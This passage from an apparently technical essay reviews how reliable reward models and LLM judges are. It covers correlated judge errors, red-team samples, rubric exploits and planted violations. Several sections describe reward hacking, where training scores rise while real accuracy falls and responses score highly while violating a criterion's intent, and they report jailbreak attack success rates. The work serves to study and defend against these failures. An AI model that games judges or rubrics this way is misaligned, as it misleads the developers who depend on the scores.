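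Some reward models also estimate their own confidence, and these estimates can be accurate on familiar data. *WildReward* (2026) reports an average gap of less than 3 percentage points between predicted and actual accuracy, and 87% accuracy on the more confident half of its predictions. But it tuned the confidence estimates on one half of a benchmark and tested them on the other, so the test involved no distribution shift. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, two of them ensembles, and found that none was consistently best. Starting from a model already trained to score responses often mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be overconfident. The comparison deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

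*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge's confidence during training. The researchers calibrated the judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and used its estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the judge was never too generous on average. Distribution shift therefore doesn't always make a scorer unreliable. However, these questions had an answer key, and 100 steps may be too few for problems to appear. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate medical benchmark until about step 240, when it reached 31.2%. Its benchmark score then declined while its score on the training criteria rose to 72%.

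Ensembles have helped less than one might hope. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) made ten reward models with little compute by attaching ten small scoring layers to one frozen language model. Their scores differed substantially on a standard benchmark. But all ten layers use the same internal representation of a response, so information missing from that representation can't make their scores differ.

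*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) measured this limitation in an ensemble of models that also use frozen features but predict how a block moves in a simulation. By the tenth step, prediction error was 2.6 times as high for unfamiliar actions as for familiar ones, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as high. By step 50, disagreement was lower for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones.

Using unrelated models doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four models from different developers, one of which was the model in training. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but eventually it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Afrin and Shihab used the average score of five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each such problem. The chosen answer was correct for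 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. The ensemble still beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points.

### Unanimous judges

The same algebra applies to language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the error of a mean, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)).

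The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%, so a developer who treated unanimous verdicts as nearly certain would have underestimated the error rate by a factor of about 450. Agreement was still informative, since the majority verdict was wrong on 36.9% of the items the judges disagreed on.

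Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was equivalent to slightly more independent judges, about 2.7. Using models from different companies helped little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

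### Weighting judges by confidence

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used both confidence and disagreement to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and science rubrics. Two judges read the whole rubric and rate each response from 1 to 5. The method looks at the probability each judge assigns to every rating, and calculates the average rating and its variance. A judge's weight is

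weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

so a judge that puts all its probability on one rating gets a weight of 1, and a judge that is torn between ratings gets less. This variance measures hesitation over a single response, unlike the variance across responses that Shen and colleagues used to weight criteria.

The method also discards disputed responses. If a response's two ratings differ by more than a threshold, usually 1.2 points, the method replaces its reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. This gives the response an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

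| Reward used in training | Judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Plain mean | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.307 |
| Plain mean, disputed responses dropped | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.347 |
| Confidence-weighted mean | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.330 |
| Confidence-weighted mean, disputed responses dropped | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.364 |

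Neither kind of average beat the best single judge until the researchers dropped the disputed responses. The full method also came first when a model from another family regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

The medical gains may be less certain than they look. On a subset of HealthBench, the plain mean scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of responses dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% should hurt when dropping 5% helps. Differences between training runs could explain some of this, and the reported intervals for HealthBench don't appear to account for those differences.

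Like the weights of Pan and colleagues, confidence weights can favour a judge that is consistently wrong. Suppose a recipe reply recommends pink chicken. A careful judge gives equal probability to ratings of 1 and 3, while a broken judge gives every reply a 5 with complete certainty. The careful judge's rating has a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5, while the broken judge gets the full weight of 1. The weighted mean is 4.0, which is closer to the broken judge's rating than the plain mean of 3.5.

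The ratings differ by 3 points, so the method would drop this reply. If both judges gave each of the other seven replies in the group a 5, the dangerous reply's advantage would go from −2.65 to zero, and the careful judge's correct warning would have no effect. If both judges had missed the danger and given the reply a 5, it would have kept its full reward. Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't remove biases that the judges share and that it may discard cases in which only one judge notices a safety issue.

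### From overall scores to single criteria

Shared errors matter just as much when a panel applies one yes-or-no criterion. Suppose five judges each miss 20% of the replies that recommend eating pink chicken. A majority vote misses 5.8% of these replies if the judges' misses are independent, but 20% if all five miss the same ones. Testing the panel only on safe replies would not reveal this difference.

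The measured correlations and gains don't carry over as easily to narrow criteria. Most of these studies concern overall scores or general classification tasks, and a narrow criterion may offer fewer ways to earn a high score without deserving it. The studies also didn't measure how much scores vary between responses. Low disagreement among scorers doesn't show whether a criterion is trivial. If it is trivial, the low spread in its scores still doesn't show whether its judges share errors.

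In both cases the sample lacks the responses that would expose an error. A large enough random sample will include a rare violation, but it may not help with distribution shift. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, list-filled replies were uncommon in the preference data because the model only began to write so many of them during training. More of the old responses would not have shown that change, so a developer also needs gold labels on responses from the trained model.

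## Red-team data as a test of settled-looking criteria

A developer who suspects that a sample contains no violations can try to produce some by red-teaming. Testers, who may be people or other language models, write requests meant to make a model break a particular rule, and they keep the responses. These responses supply triggering cases that an ordinary sample would rarely contain.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish red-teaming as an existence proof from red-teaming as a measurement. A developer needs only one dangerous reply that the judge passes to prove that it can miss dangerous advice about chicken, but to measure how often it does, the developer needs many dangerous replies and has to consider how the testers found them.

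### Searching instead of sampling

Published test sets can miss rare failures, just as random samples can. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight such sets. If one response in a thousand is harmful, AdvBench's 520 prompts have a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses, and the largest set's 2,100 prompts have a 12% chance.

A red-team search can provide evidence far more efficiently than a fixed list of prompts if its results differ between safe and unsafe models. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign would find a fault in 90% of unsafe models and report one in 10% of safe models, so finding nothing is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to give equally strong evidence, if harmful responses made up 0.1% of an unsafe model's output and 0.05% of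 a safe model's. But if the campaign also reported a fault in 85% of safe models, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely for a safe model. By the same reasoning, a response so contrived that it fools both careful and careless judges can't be used to tell them apart.

Red-team responses are also easy to overcount. A tester who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. Testers also reuse what works, so their responses come in families with correlated results. As with Kohli's nine judges, these provide less information than the same number of independent results would. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 500 responses provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. Sixty rewordings of one dangerous recipe are therefore much weaker evidence of a judge's sensitivity than 60 different dangerous recipes.

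Harder cases can make a settled-looking test informative again. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 safety report that recent models were close to perfect on its standard test of disallowed content, and that the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes. It replaced the test with more challenging conversations. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI described these as built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. The near-perfect scores on the old test partly reflected how easy its requests were.

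### Agreement and exploits

Judges who agree on ordinary responses may still reward a response that violates a criterion's purpose. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) measured both agreement and this kind of failure for six sources of reusable rubrics. One, AgentEval, writes criteria from a description of the task. The other five, including the paper's own method, derive criteria from people's preferences between pairs of responses.

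Three judges scored the same 500 pairs of responses from each of four preference datasets to measure agreement. The test of how easily each criterion could be exploited used a language model, which read the criterion and wrote 500 responses designed to score highly while violating its intent. For example, a shop's assistant might invent a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days, and still score highly on "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge scored each response from 0 to 10, and a third model, the verifier, checked whether those that scored at least 7 were exploits. The exploit rate is the share of the 500 responses that the verifier confirmed as exploits.

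| Source of rubrics | Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Exploit rate | Share of criteria that apply to a typical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 82% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 63% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% | 58% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% | 40% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% | 75% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 3% |

AgentEval had the highest agreement, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement but also the lowest exploit rate. Inverse CAI ranked second for agreement and last for resistance to exploits. Across the six sources, the correlation between the rankings on the two measures is −0.37, which is compatible with no relationship for so few sources. Agreement on ordinary pairs therefore did not predict how well the criteria resisted exploits.

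A low exploit rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. The last column, which Roy and colleagues measured on one of the four datasets, shows that Auto-Rubric's criteria hardly ever applied. They suggest that this gave the attacker little to target, and that AgentEval's broad criteria, such as helpfulness, are hard to violate clearly. In both cases the rate could be low because the attacks seldom tested the judge, much as the chicken criterion's variance was low on safe replies.

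The exploit rate also doesn't measure the share of violations that the judge misses. For PReMISE's original rubrics, an average of 232 out of 500 attacks per criterion were confirmed exploits. The judge missed 46% of the violations if the other 268 responses were also violations and it scored them low, but it missed all of them if those 268 were decent responses that the attacker had failed to corrupt. The verifier checked only high-scoring responses, so the published rates can't show where between 46% and 100% the judge's miss rate falls.

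### Repairing criteria with failed cases

Roy and colleagues then used the exploits to rewrite the PReMISE criteria. They gave a language model each criterion along with examples of right and wrong verdicts, and it proposed edits from a fixed list. An edit could state when the criterion applies, name something the judge should not reward, or cap the score in certain cases. They kept an edit only if, on development data, it lowered the exploit rate without lowering agreement.

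The first version of the repair cut the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement moved only from 0.531 to 0.519. When the researchers let agreement fall further, to 0.488, the exploit rate fell to 29.9%. They describe the first version as an improvement on both measures, but agreement fell slightly on all four datasets. That fall is too small to matter much in practice. More importantly, agreement barely changed even though the repair removed more than a fifth of the exploits. A developer who monitored only agreement would have had no reason to make this repair and a slight reason to reject it.

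The result depends on the verifier. Three human annotators labelled 42 high-scoring responses, 25 from the attacker and 17 ordinary. The verifier flagged 22 as exploits and was right about 16, a precision of 72.7%. It found 16 of the 19 real exploits, or 84.2%. With only 22 flagged responses, the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 89%.

Precision also depends on the mix of cases. The annotators found no exploits among the 17 ordinary responses, but 19 among the 25 attacks. If the verifier's error rates were the same for both groups, its precision on attacks alone would be about 91%, so the overall figure of 72.7% may make the exploit rates look less trustworthy than they are. The other six attacks turned out to be good responses, so a developer can't use the attacker's intention as a gold verdict.

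Roy and colleagues designed their method for rubrics that reflect human preferences. Their study leaves out an important group of criteria, the safety rules that should override those preferences.

### Judging what another judge has flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges directly, by comparing their verdicts with human labels on the results of attacks. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five common types of attack. They wanted to know how judges cope with three changes from the data on which developers usually validate them:

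- *Attack shift*: an attack can distort the model's writing.
- *Model shift*: each model has its own way of answering.
- *Data shift*: some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise than others.

An initial judge, StrongREJECT, scored every response, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They labelled 1,437 of these responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so by the human labels, almost four in five of the initial judge's flags were false. The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless one. It also gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The larger number is right, because it matches both the sum of those two counts and the sum of the 2,370 responses the researchers labelled and the 4,272 labelled by hired workers.

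The researchers next made a balanced set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, and ran four other judges on it. Average accuracy was only slightly above chance (50%) and varied with the combination of model and attack. With unmodified requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for flagging a response would not have helped much. For one judge, the chance that a harmful Llama response scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

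These figures depend heavily on how the researchers selected the responses. If one of the four judges had been an exact copy of StrongREJECT, it would have flagged every response, because the set contained only responses that StrongREJECT flags. Its accuracy would have been exactly 50%, even if it was excellent at judging attack outputs in general, because the set excluded all the refusals it correctly left unflagged. The near-chance accuracy is good evidence that these judges can't reliably correct another judge's flags, but much weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that judges are little better than a coin flip in adversarial testing.

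The study provides very little evidence about how much harm the judges missed. Nobody labelled the responses that the initial judge passed, because most were refusals and checking them would have used up the budget. That was a reasonable choice, but any harm the initial judge missed is among those responses. If it passed 100,000 responses and 1% were harmful, it missed 1,000 harmful responses and caught 1,437, for a sensitivity of 59%. If none were harmful, its sensitivity was 100%. For the other four judges, the labels measure sensitivity only on harm that the initial judge caught, which is probably easier to spot.

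Averaging the judges' scores still produced no clear correlation with the human ratings. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Like reward models in an ensemble, they shared errors. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that every other judge got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the two accuracy rates would have been about the same.

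The researchers suggest that future studies use the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, where average accuracy was 70%. That average is partly inflated because they chose the requests by accuracy on the same data. Using this set would make comparisons between attacks more trustworthy, but it is a poor test of a judge, because removing the cases that judges get wrong recreates the original problem that a weak judge can look reliable. The researchers' other new dataset is more useful for testing judges because it contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly.

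### Samples in which nearly everything fails

A red-team sample can be as one-sided as an ordinary one, with nearly every response failing instead of passing. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) started with 45 prompts that tested reasoning, instruction following and tool use. A program rewrote each prompt until a deliberately weak model failed it. Three judges decided whether each response was a failure, and a fourth model settled any disagreement. All 45 prompts ended in a confirmed failure.

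Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of responses, but kappa was between −0.11 and −0.05. As with any lopsided sample, chance alone would produce about as much agreement as was observed. The published figures fit the 30 prompts of a pilot study rather than the full 45. If the published counts of pass verdicts are applied to 45 prompts, agreement would be 87% to 91% and kappa −0.07 to −0.03, so the conclusion is the same.

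One judge passed a single response and the other two passed three each. The panel split on exactly seven responses, so each of these seven passes was a lone dissent. Five of the splits were on instruction-following and none were on reasoning. Khandelwal recommends reporting disagreement by category for this reason. Such reporting helps locate difficult cases, but unanimity on reasoning could mean either that the failures were obvious or that all three judges were quick to fail a response.

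The final verdict was "fail" on all 45 responses, so a broken judge that returned "fail" whatever the text would have matched every one. The three real judges matched 44, 42 and 42. This is the opposite of the broken judge that passed 200 safe recipes. If the final verdicts are right, the judges missed about 5% of failures (7 of 135 verdicts). The sample would then contain no good responses, so it can't be used to measure how often the judges fail one. To measure that, a developer has to add good responses, preferably including some that look like failures.

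### Why red-team failure rates are too high

Red-team data exaggerates how often a model fails, largely by design. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.5 report that error rates on its challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's later safety report, that typical performance matters more for most kinds of disallowed content. If hateful output is rare in practice, it matters little that a determined user can provoke some.

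Difficult requests are only part of the reason. Many studies count an attack as successful if any one of several responses is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. In their experiment, 83% of requests, sent in their original wording, succeeded at least once in 50 attempts against Llama 2 7B. An earlier study of the same model, with a somewhat different judge, reported 31% for single attempts.

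Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 200 will produce about 50 false flags in 10,000 harmless responses, and a single false flag is enough for the attack to count as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated attempts had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

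Some requests in red-team datasets aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from a published test set. Under OpenAI's policy, answering was clearly a violation in one case, borderline in seven and clearly allowed in two.

### Which numbers to take from a red-team sample

A developer testing a judge can use a red-team sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate, neither of which depends directly on how many triggering cases the testers found. The trigger rate itself has to come from a random sample of ordinary use.

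The two error rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Suppose a red team collects 200 recipe replies, and experts find that 120 are dangerous and 80 are safe. The judge flags 108 of the dangerous replies and eight of the safe ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its false-flag rate is 10%. The developer then runs the judge on 10,000 ordinary replies, and it flags 60.

If the judge's false-flag rate were 10% in ordinary use, it would have flagged about 1,000 ordinary replies even if every one was safe, but it flagged only 60. The red team's safe replies must have been unusually hard to judge, perhaps because many of them mentioned pink chicken to warn against it. The developer can measure the false-flag rate for ordinary use by having experts read the 60 flagged replies. If nine are dangerous and 51 are safe, the rate is about 0.5%.

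Sensitivity is harder to check. If it is 90% in ordinary use as well, the judge caught nine of about ten dangerous replies in 10,000. If it is only 50%, there were about 18, and the judge missed nine. Experts could distinguish these cases directly only by reading thousands of unflagged replies to find a handful of violations.

There is good reason to doubt that error rates will carry over unchanged from benchmarks to real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two public attack benchmarks were at least three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Kaur argues that without an assumption linking the two, a clean benchmark result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. The comparison covers only ordinary queries, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attackers' requests.

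A judge's error rates can differ even between two red-team samples. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. But its sensitivity is 90% and its false-flag rate 30% on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, which makes the first system look less safe even though the two are equally safe. In practice, researchers testing Claude 2.1 found that two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from it for harm, an error they rarely made with other models.

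Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and type of attack. These separate rates also give a developer an indirect check on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches about 90% of violations of every kind, from every model tested, it plausibly catches a similar share in ordinary use. If it catches 99% of replies that openly recommend pink chicken but 40% of those that give too short a roasting time, the average is a poor guide to ordinary use, because it depends on how many of each the red team produced. Honest mistakes about cooking times are probably the more common danger in ordinary use, so the developer should plan for the 40% rate.

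## Tests that make a criterion fail on purpose

A red team provokes violations but has little control over their form. A developer who edits responses can choose the violation, keep everything else the same and usually know the gold verdict in advance. AgentEval's deletion test was a crude version of this because it removed random sentences, which may not affect what a criterion measures. More recent methods aim each edit at a single criterion, to test either whether the criterion matters or whether the judge notices a violation.

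### Two pairs of responses

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, test each proposed criterion before adding it to a rubric. A language model writes a response that satisfies the new criterion and all the existing ones, then edits it as little as possible so that it violates only the new one. A comparator, which sees the user's request but not the rubric, picks the better of the two responses.

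If the original wins, the criterion may matter, but the edit may also have made the response worse in other ways. In the paper's example, the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. The original response factorises three of the numbers and then explains why 29 is prime. To violate the criterion, the editor removes all the reasoning and leaves only the letter of the answer. The comparator picks the original because it gives a justification, regardless of the number of steps.

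To correct for this, the model creates a second pair by writing the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then editing it to comply. In the example, the model's first answer gave a good one-step argument, that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting the argument into two steps made it no better, so the comparator judged the two answers tied and the method rejected the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if the response that satisfies it wins in both pairs.

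The test's result doesn't depend on how often ordinary responses violate the criterion. Suppose 99% of recipe replies satisfy "never advises serving chicken pink" and the same share satisfy "lists the ingredients first", so the two criteria have the same variance. The chicken criterion would pass the test, because correcting the one line that recommends pink chicken clearly improves an otherwise excellent recipe. The ingredients criterion probably wouldn't, because an excellent recipe that introduces its ingredients along the way may not get better when they are moved to the top.

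How often responses already satisfy a criterion still affects how much it can achieve in training. Let p be the share of responses that already satisfy the criterion, among those that satisfy the rest of the rubric. Let Δ be the average quality of responses that satisfy it minus the average quality of those that don't. *Rubrics on Trial* proves that training a model to satisfy the criterion every time raises average quality by (1 − p)Δ, provided that training changes the model no more than necessary. At p = 0.99, the gain is 1% of Δ, which is negligible for a criterion about the order of the ingredients but may be worthwhile for one about food poisoning. The paired edits indicate whether Δ is positive, but they don't measure its size.

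The researchers also took 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks and had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to a copy of each. When two language models read the original and the altered copy, they chose the better rubric 15% to 72% of the time, and did worse than chance in five of six tests. When the models instead compared responses written to satisfy each rubric, they were right 65% to 91% of the time.

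Rubrics built with both pairs picked the preferred response 79.2% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics built with only the first pair scored 76.1%, and those built with only the second scored 77.3%. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt scored 71.1%, and the best rival method scored 76.0%. The researchers warn that the comparator may misjudge responses it can't check, such as complex code.

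These pairs can't measure how well a judge detects violations. The method keeps an edit only if a language model confirms that the verdict changed, so it excludes any violation that this model misses. The same model's sensitivity on the remaining pairs would be 100% by construction.

### Planted violations as a test of the judge

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a small model write two responses to each of 500 health conversations, one meant to satisfy a HealthBench criterion and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged both. It passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 usable pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of these failures may come from the writing model, because a small model may not succeed in violating a medical criterion. The best current judges are also much stronger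 than Qwen2.5-7B. The figure doesn't show how often the judge passed both responses and how often it failed both.

One of the two errors can be much more common than the other. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while the fourth did the opposite. One judge's safety filter also disproportionately refused to grade the violations. A developer who treats refusals as missing data could lose many of the triggering cases the test needs.

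In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues planted 547 defects in software system diagrams and asked judges to list what was wrong. GPT-5 mini found 86.6% of the defects and GPT-5.3 Codex found 87.1%. But on unaltered diagrams, human reviewers accepted only 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's complaints, compared with 63.7% of Codex's. A judge that complains about everything will find most planted defects. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, guards against this by showing each judge the altered and original versions of a step separately. It counts a defect as caught only if the judge flags the altered version and not the original.

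Detection rates also varied with the kind of defect. The judges detected 97.8% of attributes that came from an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of missing attributes. Delcourt and colleagues warn that a test set full of easy defects makes a judge look better than it is.

If a planted defect doesn't lower the score, the rubric may be at fault. In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plant defects in a good response and revise the rubric when the score barely falls. One tahini recipe still scored 100 out of 100 after an edit added the false claim that toasting sesame seeds fully removes their oils. None of the seven criteria penalised the claim, so the method added a criterion on factual accuracy. In another case, a criterion already ruled out major calculation errors, but the judge gave full marks to a response that multiplied 130 by 60 and got 78,000. The score fell to 82 once the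 criterion mentioned intermediate calculations.

### Planted and natural mistakes

Planted violations may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in AI conference papers to test automatic reviewers. Human raters audited 50 of them and found that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences, which could reveal that they were planted, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

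Some edits meant to violate a criterion don't violate it. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged a paper's soundness. A perfect judge would therefore flag only about 90% of them, and a developer who hadn't checked the edits would count the rest as misses.

Plausible violations aren't necessarily representative either. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of a language model's faulty programs for human work and rated its errors more plausible than real students' errors. But two kinds of error made up 68% of the model's errors, while the students' errors were more varied.

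Real failures are a better starting point than invented ones. *Mubric* draws on 201 types of defect that a language model extracted from 1,000 real pairs of better and worse responses. In a test with one judge, the judge picked the preferred response 51.8% of the time using the resulting rubrics. When a model invented the defects for each task instead, accuracy was 44.2%, lower than the 47.9% for unrevised rubrics. The researchers excluded safety tasks, so the size of the benefit may differ there.

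A developer can also check how many natural errors the planted ones cover. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for multiplication and found that the planted errors included nearly all the mistakes in 100 of a model's faulty solutions. Exact matches are much less likely in prose, but a developer can sort known failures into kinds and make sure the planted set includes each kind. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests error detectors for mathematical models, reports results on clean, planted and natural cases separately, partly because a natural case may contain several interacting errors.

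### Criteria that every response should pass

A criterion can matter, and the judge can apply it well, even when every response gets the same verdict. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that tests rubrics for spreadsheet tasks against several attempts at each task. They call a constant verdict "a diagnostic flag, not sufficient evidence that the criterion is defective". For example, every attempt may satisfy a safety requirement or follow an instruction to leave something unchanged. A developer therefore has to check the criterion against the task before removing it.

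In the paper's example, a user wants a column of totals on one sheet and no changes to the others. All three attempts calculate the totals correctly, so the criterion about totals can't rank them. Without it, though, a fourth attempt with wrong totals could get full marks. Preserving existing cells is a large part of the real tasks, where the median spreadsheet has 142 cells to check and 6,374 to leave alone. The system varies the models and settings used to generate the attempts, because most criteria would look constant if every attempt were strong. The experiments evaluated the whole system, so they don't show how much the constant criteria contributed.

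A criterion helps rank responses only if its verdicts on them differ. Its value as a safeguard depends on how much harm a violation would do and whether the judge would catch it. A developer can therefore leave a criterion out of a ranking and still check responses against it.

A safeguard also works poorly as one term in a weighted average, because a response's other merits can make up for a violation. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the full score a response keeps after failing one essential criterion. Under the recipe rubric with weights of 5, 2 and −3, an otherwise perfect reply that recommends pink chicken keeps 70%. A developer can avoid this by failing such a reply outright or sending it to a person for review.

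In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe 21 criteria that work this way at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. They range from crisis handling to truncated answers. On 2,482 test cases, the median criterion flagged one case, and eight flagged none. The team kept all 21 and tested them on 570 constructed failures, with 12 to 79 for each criterion. The judges caught every failure. Sensitivity to such failures could still be as low as 73.5% for a criterion with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the team used the same failures to choose between versions of each criterion.

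For many of these criteria, a response fails only if several runs of the judge, up to five, all fail it. This rule, softer wording and different judge models together cut confirmed false flags from 3,978 to 45. But requiring unanimity can lower sensitivity. If each run independently catches a borderline violation 90% of the time, all five runs catch it only 59% of the time. The constructed failures couldn't reveal this loss because they were deliberately blatant. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their test doesn't measure how many real failures the criteria miss, and that the rule would be unsuitable for live moderation.

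### How many cases a developer needs

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a formula that works equally well for judges. To estimate a sensitivity s to within L either way, with 95% confidence, the number of triggering cases is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / L²

The product s(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5, so a developer who doesn't know the sensitivity should plan for that value. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 cases. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, or about 384.

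To find triggering cases in a random sample, a developer has to divide n by the trigger rate.

| Trigger rate | Random responses needed for 96 triggering cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 192 |
| 10% | 960 |
| 1% | 9,600 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 |

If an expert needs two minutes per response, reading 9,600 responses takes 320 hours, while reading 96 constructed violations takes about three. A sample with added violations takes far less time to review, but its overall rates don't apply to ordinary use. Suppose a judge catches 90 of 100 dangerous responses and wrongly flags two of 100 safe ones, so 98% of its flags are correct. Among 10,000 ordinary responses, if 1% are dangerous, the same error rates would produce 90 correct flags and 198 false ones, so only 31% would be correct. To estimate the rates for ordinary use, the developer has to weight each group by its share there.

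The calculation also works in reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that, in terms of sensitivity s and false-flag rate f, becomes

trigger rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

With 288 flags in 10,000 replies, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or the correct 1%. But if the false-flag rate in ordinary use is 1%, not 2%, the judge flags only 189 replies and the formula returns an impossible −0.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can mislead when error rates don't carry over to ordinary use, especially if s and f are close together, because the formula divides by their difference.

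### One criterion from start to finish

Suppose a judge passes all 200 ordinary recipe replies on the criterion "never advises serving chicken pink" in both of two runs. Paired edits suggest that the criterion matters, so the developer then tests it.

The first step is to count the triggering cases. Experts read the 200 replies and find none, so the sample provides no information about sensitivity.

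The developer then edits real replies from several models to add violations. In 50 replies, the developer adds text that openly recommends pink chicken. In another 50, the developer adds a roasting time that is too short, based on mistakes users have reported. Experts confirm that every edited reply is dangerous. The developer also collects 50 safe replies that warn against pink chicken, since these are likely to cause false flags.

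The judge grades each group separately. It misses most of the short roasting times, and its explanations show that it is looking only for the word "pink". The developer rewrites the criterion as "gives no time, temperature or sign of doneness that would leave chicken undercooked". The developer then runs a second test on new replies, because the old ones influenced the new wording.

| Replies flagged | Original wording | New wording, new replies |
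|---|---|---|
| Openly recommends pink chicken | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Gives too short a roasting time | 18 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Safe, warns against pink chicken | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Safe, ordinary | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 |

The new wording catches 88% of the short roasting times, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 94%.

The developer can now choose what to do with the criterion:

| Decision | When it fits |
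|---|---|
| Keep it in the score | Verdicts differ between ordinary responses, and gold verdicts confirm the differences |
| Rewrite it or change the judge | The criterion matters, but the judge misses violations or flags good responses |
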